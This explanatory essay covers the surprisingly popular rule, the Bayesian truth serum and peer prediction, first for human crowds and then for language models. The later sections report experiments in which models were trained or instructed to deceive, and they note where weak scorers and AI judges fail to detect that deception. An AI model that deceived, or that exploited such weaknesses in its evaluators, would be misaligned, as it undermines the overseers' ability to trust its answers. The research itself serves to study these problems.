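When most raters get a question wrong and no program can check the answer, a few raters may still know the right answer, but a majority vote ignores them. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably help, because people who are wrong are often as sure as people who are right. Some researchers have looked for other signs of knowledge, such as whether a person can predict how others will answer.

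### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a forecast of how many others will give each answer. They then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people forecast.

Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% say yes, and that they expect 82% of people to say the same. The 35% who say no realise that Philadelphia is much more famous than Harrisburg, so they expect 62% of people to say yes. The average forecast for "yes" is:

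0.65 × 82% + 0.35 × 62% = 75%

"Yes" gets 65% of the votes, below the forecast 75%, while "no" gets 35%, above the forecast 25%. The rule therefore picks "no", even though nearly twice as many people voted "yes".

The two groups forecast differently because they know different things. People who have heard of Harrisburg can easily imagine not having heard of it and can guess what mistake others will make, while people who haven't heard of it have little reason to expect disagreement. The real answers followed this pattern, with yes voters expecting almost everyone to agree with them and no voters expecting to be in the minority.

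### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues prove that no method can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone, even if everybody reasons perfectly. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence but different correct answers. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The last row of this table follows from the numbers in their example.

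| | Philadelphia (correct answer: no) | Columbia (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote yes if the statement were true | 95% | 67% |
| Would vote yes if the statement were false | 67% | 17% |
| Actually vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

People in this model know the first two rows but not whether the statement is true. On the Philadelphia question, each person's forecast therefore lies between 67% and 95%, depending on how likely they think the statement is to be true. The actual vote is at the bottom of that range, so the average forecast for "yes" is too high. On the Columbia question, the actual vote is at the top of the range, so the average forecast is too low.

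The theorem behind the rule covers questions with two possible answers. It assumes a very large group of people who share the same background knowledge, receive independent pieces of evidence and update their beliefs correctly. It also assumes that they know how common each kind of evidence would be under either answer, and that not everybody votes correctly. Under these conditions, people on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer. With three or more answers, several can get more votes than people predicted, so the researchers use a more complicated formula that compares how the voters for each answer forecast the votes for the others.

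Real people don't meet these conditions, but the rule can still work when some of them are violated. For example, it works if people simply forecast the vote that would occur if their own answer were right. A lack of good evidence is a more serious problem, because the theorem guarantees only the answer that best fits what people know, which may be false if their evidence is misleading.

### Results with people

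Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals, but each of those questions named the state's largest city, which makes the common mistake unusually easy to foresee. Errors fell by only 14% for general knowledge, where most average forecasts were between 40% and 60% and the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

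The art experiment shows how a majority vote can exaggerate an error that the voters share. Art professionals judged whether each work cost more than $30,000. When a work cost $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when only about 25% of people chose it.

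The rule was less successful in later tests on future events. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the rule with a majority vote on football games, US elections and basketball games.

| Group of forecasters | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
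| Football, students who did best on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, people who did best on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among people with proven knowledge and worse among people who only believed they had it. Most of these differences are a few games or races, so chance could explain them. The weak results also don't contradict the theorem, since nobody knows the result of a game in advance and there may be no informed minority to find.

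### Counterintuitive mathematics

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, tried a related method on problems more like the Linda problem. They let people write any answer and then asked them what others would answer. In one problem, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius, and people have to say how many times it revolves. The most common answer, which 134 people gave, was 3, the ratio of the two circumferences. Only 16 people gave the correct answer, which is 4 because the centre of the small circle travels a path four times as long as that circle's circumference.

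The method assumes that people who recognize a mistake can often predict that others will make it, while people who make the mistake can't predict the better answer. With only two possible answers, 3 and 4, it would rank 4 above 3 if more people answered 4 and predicted that others would say 3 than answered 3 and predicted 4. With more answers, it looks for the ranking that best fits this pattern. It correctly ranked 4 first.

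The method also solved a problem about statistics that people often get wrong. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and the rest are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time reports seeing a blue taxi. Many people say that there is an 80% chance the taxi was blue, but this ignores how rare blue taxis are:

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 41%

People who answered 41% often predicted that others would say 80%. The method's top answer was correct on 29 of 35 mathematical problems, and the most common answer was correct on 24. Over all 152 problems, including Go positions, general knowledge and the pronunciation of Chinese characters, the method's top answer was correct on 134 and the most common answer on 116.

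This is the best available evidence that people's forecasts can reveal a counterintuitive truth. However, some of the problems were famous puzzles, and people who have read the solution to a puzzle have usually read about the common mistake too. Many of the participants were students at top Chinese universities. The Go result is reassuring because those positions had no famous mistakes, and the method still solved 28 of 30, while the most common answer was right in 23.

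The method puts a very small minority at a disadvantage because it counts people instead of percentages. Even if all 16 people who answered 4 had predicted 3, the wrong answer, 3, would have ranked higher in a comparison of the two if 17 of the 134 people who gave it had predicted 4.

### Paying for honest answers

The surprisingly popular rule developed from the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004 to reward honest answers that nobody can check. People again give an answer and a forecast. They earn points for an accurate forecast, and their answer earns:

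log(share of people who gave the answer / share that people forecast)

With the average forecasts in the Philadelphia example, "no" scores log(35/25), or 0.34, and "yes" scores log(65/75), or −0.14. The original formula uses a geometric average of the forecasts, which would change these figures slightly.

In a large enough group, a person who expects everyone else to be honest does best by answering honestly. This incentive doesn't correct shared errors, because a rater who sincerely thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is already being honest. The 2017 work added the claim that the same comparison between votes and forecasts can show which answer is true.

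*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the serum as a training reward for language models and describes two weaknesses. First, honesty isn't always the best strategy when there are only three respondents. Second, the formula gave a generous score to one group of training responses in which the answers had all converged on one option while the forecasts still varied. If models converged on a misconception in this way, the reward would encourage it.

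### Scoring a model by what its answer predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a similar idea, called peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a small model that may be unable to answer it acts as the scorer. The scorer estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading the answer that is up for evaluation. An answer earns a high score if it makes the other models' answers easier to predict:

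score of answer s = sum over other answers t of [log P(t | s) − log P(t)]

Here P(t) is the probability that the scorer gives to answer t without help, and P(t | s) is the probability it gives to t after reading answer s. If reading s raises the probability of t from 10% to 20%, the score of s is log 2, or about 0.69. If reading s lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.69. With several scorers, the method adds their scores.

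The reasoning is that a well-informed answer carries information about the world, which also influences what other models answer. A model that understands a problem may also help the scorer predict others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior expectations, no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They also prove an approximate version for models with different expectations, if there are enough participants and scorers. As with the truth serum, honesty here means reporting what one believes, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception counts as honest.

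In their training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The only scorer was a much smaller model, SmolLM-135M. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by using direct preference optimisation on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. They used the correct answers only to measure the result.

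The experiment shows that a very weak model can provide a useful training signal, but it doesn't show that the signal can teach a model something new. The 8B model could already answer many of the questions correctly before the deceptive training. Three of the four models that supplied answers were also answering honestly. When the researchers applied the same training to a model that had not been trained to deceive, its accuracy hardly changed.

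### Comparison with AI judges

Qiu and colleagues also had AI judges rate each answer from 1 to 10. Training on peer prediction scores from the 0.135B model restored more accuracy than training on ratings from a 7B judge. The judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well even when the models were over 100 times larger than the scorer. The researchers think a weak scorer has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

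Peer prediction did less well at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. The table shows the correlation between a method's scores and whether individual answers were correct.

| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A developer with a capable judge would therefore do better to use that judge in this test. Peer prediction is more attractive when the model under evaluation is much stronger than any judge the developer trusts. The subject also matters, since the correlation between average scores and average accuracy across groups of questions was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, where one might expect many popular misconceptions.

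### When the mistake is shared

The surprisingly popular rule can overcome a mistake that most people make, but only if enough people avoid it and the others underestimate how many do. On the Linda problem, 15% of students chose the correct answer, so the rule would select it only if the average forecast for it was below 15%. Suppose that the students who got it wrong expected 10% of people to disagree with them, and those who got it right expected 30% to agree. The average forecast would be 13%, and the rule would select the correct answer. But if one student in five found forecasting too hard and wrote 50%, the average would rise to about 20% and the rule would select the wrong answer.

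The rule also doesn't distinguish knowledge from an unusual belief. Suppose that 5% of people think the moon landings were fake and expect 20% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 3% to think so. The average forecast is then 3.85%, which is below the actual 5%, so the rule selects "fake" as the correct answer.

If nobody knows the truth, people's forecasts of others' answers contain no information about it. In the Watanabe illusion, for example, hardly anyone chose the correct dot, and those few may have been right by chance, without any insight into why others are wrong. The rule is more likely to work for the Müller-Lyer illusion, because many people have learned about it and can predict the usual answer, but a developer has little need for the rule there because they can measure the lines.

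Peer prediction can actively punish a correct minority. Suppose that 80% of the models give the same wrong answer, and that the scorer thinks the majority is equally likely to favour either of two answers by four to one. Before reading anything, it gives each answer a probability of 50%. After reading one model's answer, it raises the probability that another model will agree to 68%. Most of the other models give the wrong answer, so the average score per comparison is:

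wrong answer: 0.8 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.16

right answer: 0.2 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ −0.30

Training on these scores would make the wrong answer more common. A correct answer might avoid this if it also explained the tempting mistake, because the explanation could help the scorer predict what other models would write. The answers in the experiments included several hundred words of reasoning, which is enough room for such an explanation, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this on common misconceptions.

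In tests with four participants and a 7B scorer, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller scorer, honest answers usually still earned more, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Shared misconceptions should make the problem harder, because models that share one all give the same wrong answer, whereas deceptive models may invent different falsehoods.

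### How often language models agree on errors

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. According to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), more capable models' errors are more strongly correlated.

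Agreement is more useful when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models was the best practical way to choose among 12 candidate answers on every reasoning benchmark that wasn't already nearly solved. But its formula for predicting when this works includes a minimum error rate, caused by shared mistakes, that adding models can't reduce.

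Choosing the surprisingly popular answer instead of the majority answer hasn't helped language models much. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) reported gains over majority voting with conventional classifiers. But *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested four language models on 871 questions about computer code and found that the surprisingly popular rule and every version of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A small test that included questions from TruthfulQA gave a similar result.

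Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, also found that the majority answer was right more often than the surprisingly popular one, both in theory and in a simulation with four models and two possible answers. In the simulation, the majority was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. Another possible reason is that the researchers calculated each forecast from how often the models had agreed across many questions, so the forecasts couldn't account for a tempting wrong answer to a particular question.

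One proposed method gives more weight to models that seem more accurate, estimating their accuracy from how they agree with one another, without using the correct answers. On questions where at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option, this raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, which still left about three quarters of the questions wrong.

### The missing test on raters' choices

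No published study seems to have applied the surprisingly popular rule or peer prediction to raters' preference data for illusions or counterintuitive statistics. Kong and colleagues used some suitable problems, including the taxi problem, but their participants wrote answers instead of choosing between two responses from a model. Ai and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but language models cast the votes. Their weighting method matched the dataset's labels 73.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote. Because they treated those labels as correct, the test couldn't reveal errors in the labels.

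To test the rule directly, researchers could ask each rater to choose the more accurate of two responses and then forecast what share of other raters will choose each one. This would be fairly quick. In the general knowledge experiment by Prelec and colleagues, people took only 17 seconds on average to answer a question, state their confidence and make a forecast, although reading two long responses would take more time. The intuitive answer should be correct for some of the questions, so that researchers can count how often the rule overturns a correct majority. If the rule corrected many more wrong majorities than it overturned correct ones, developers could use it to decide which votes to discount in the reweighting methods described earlier.
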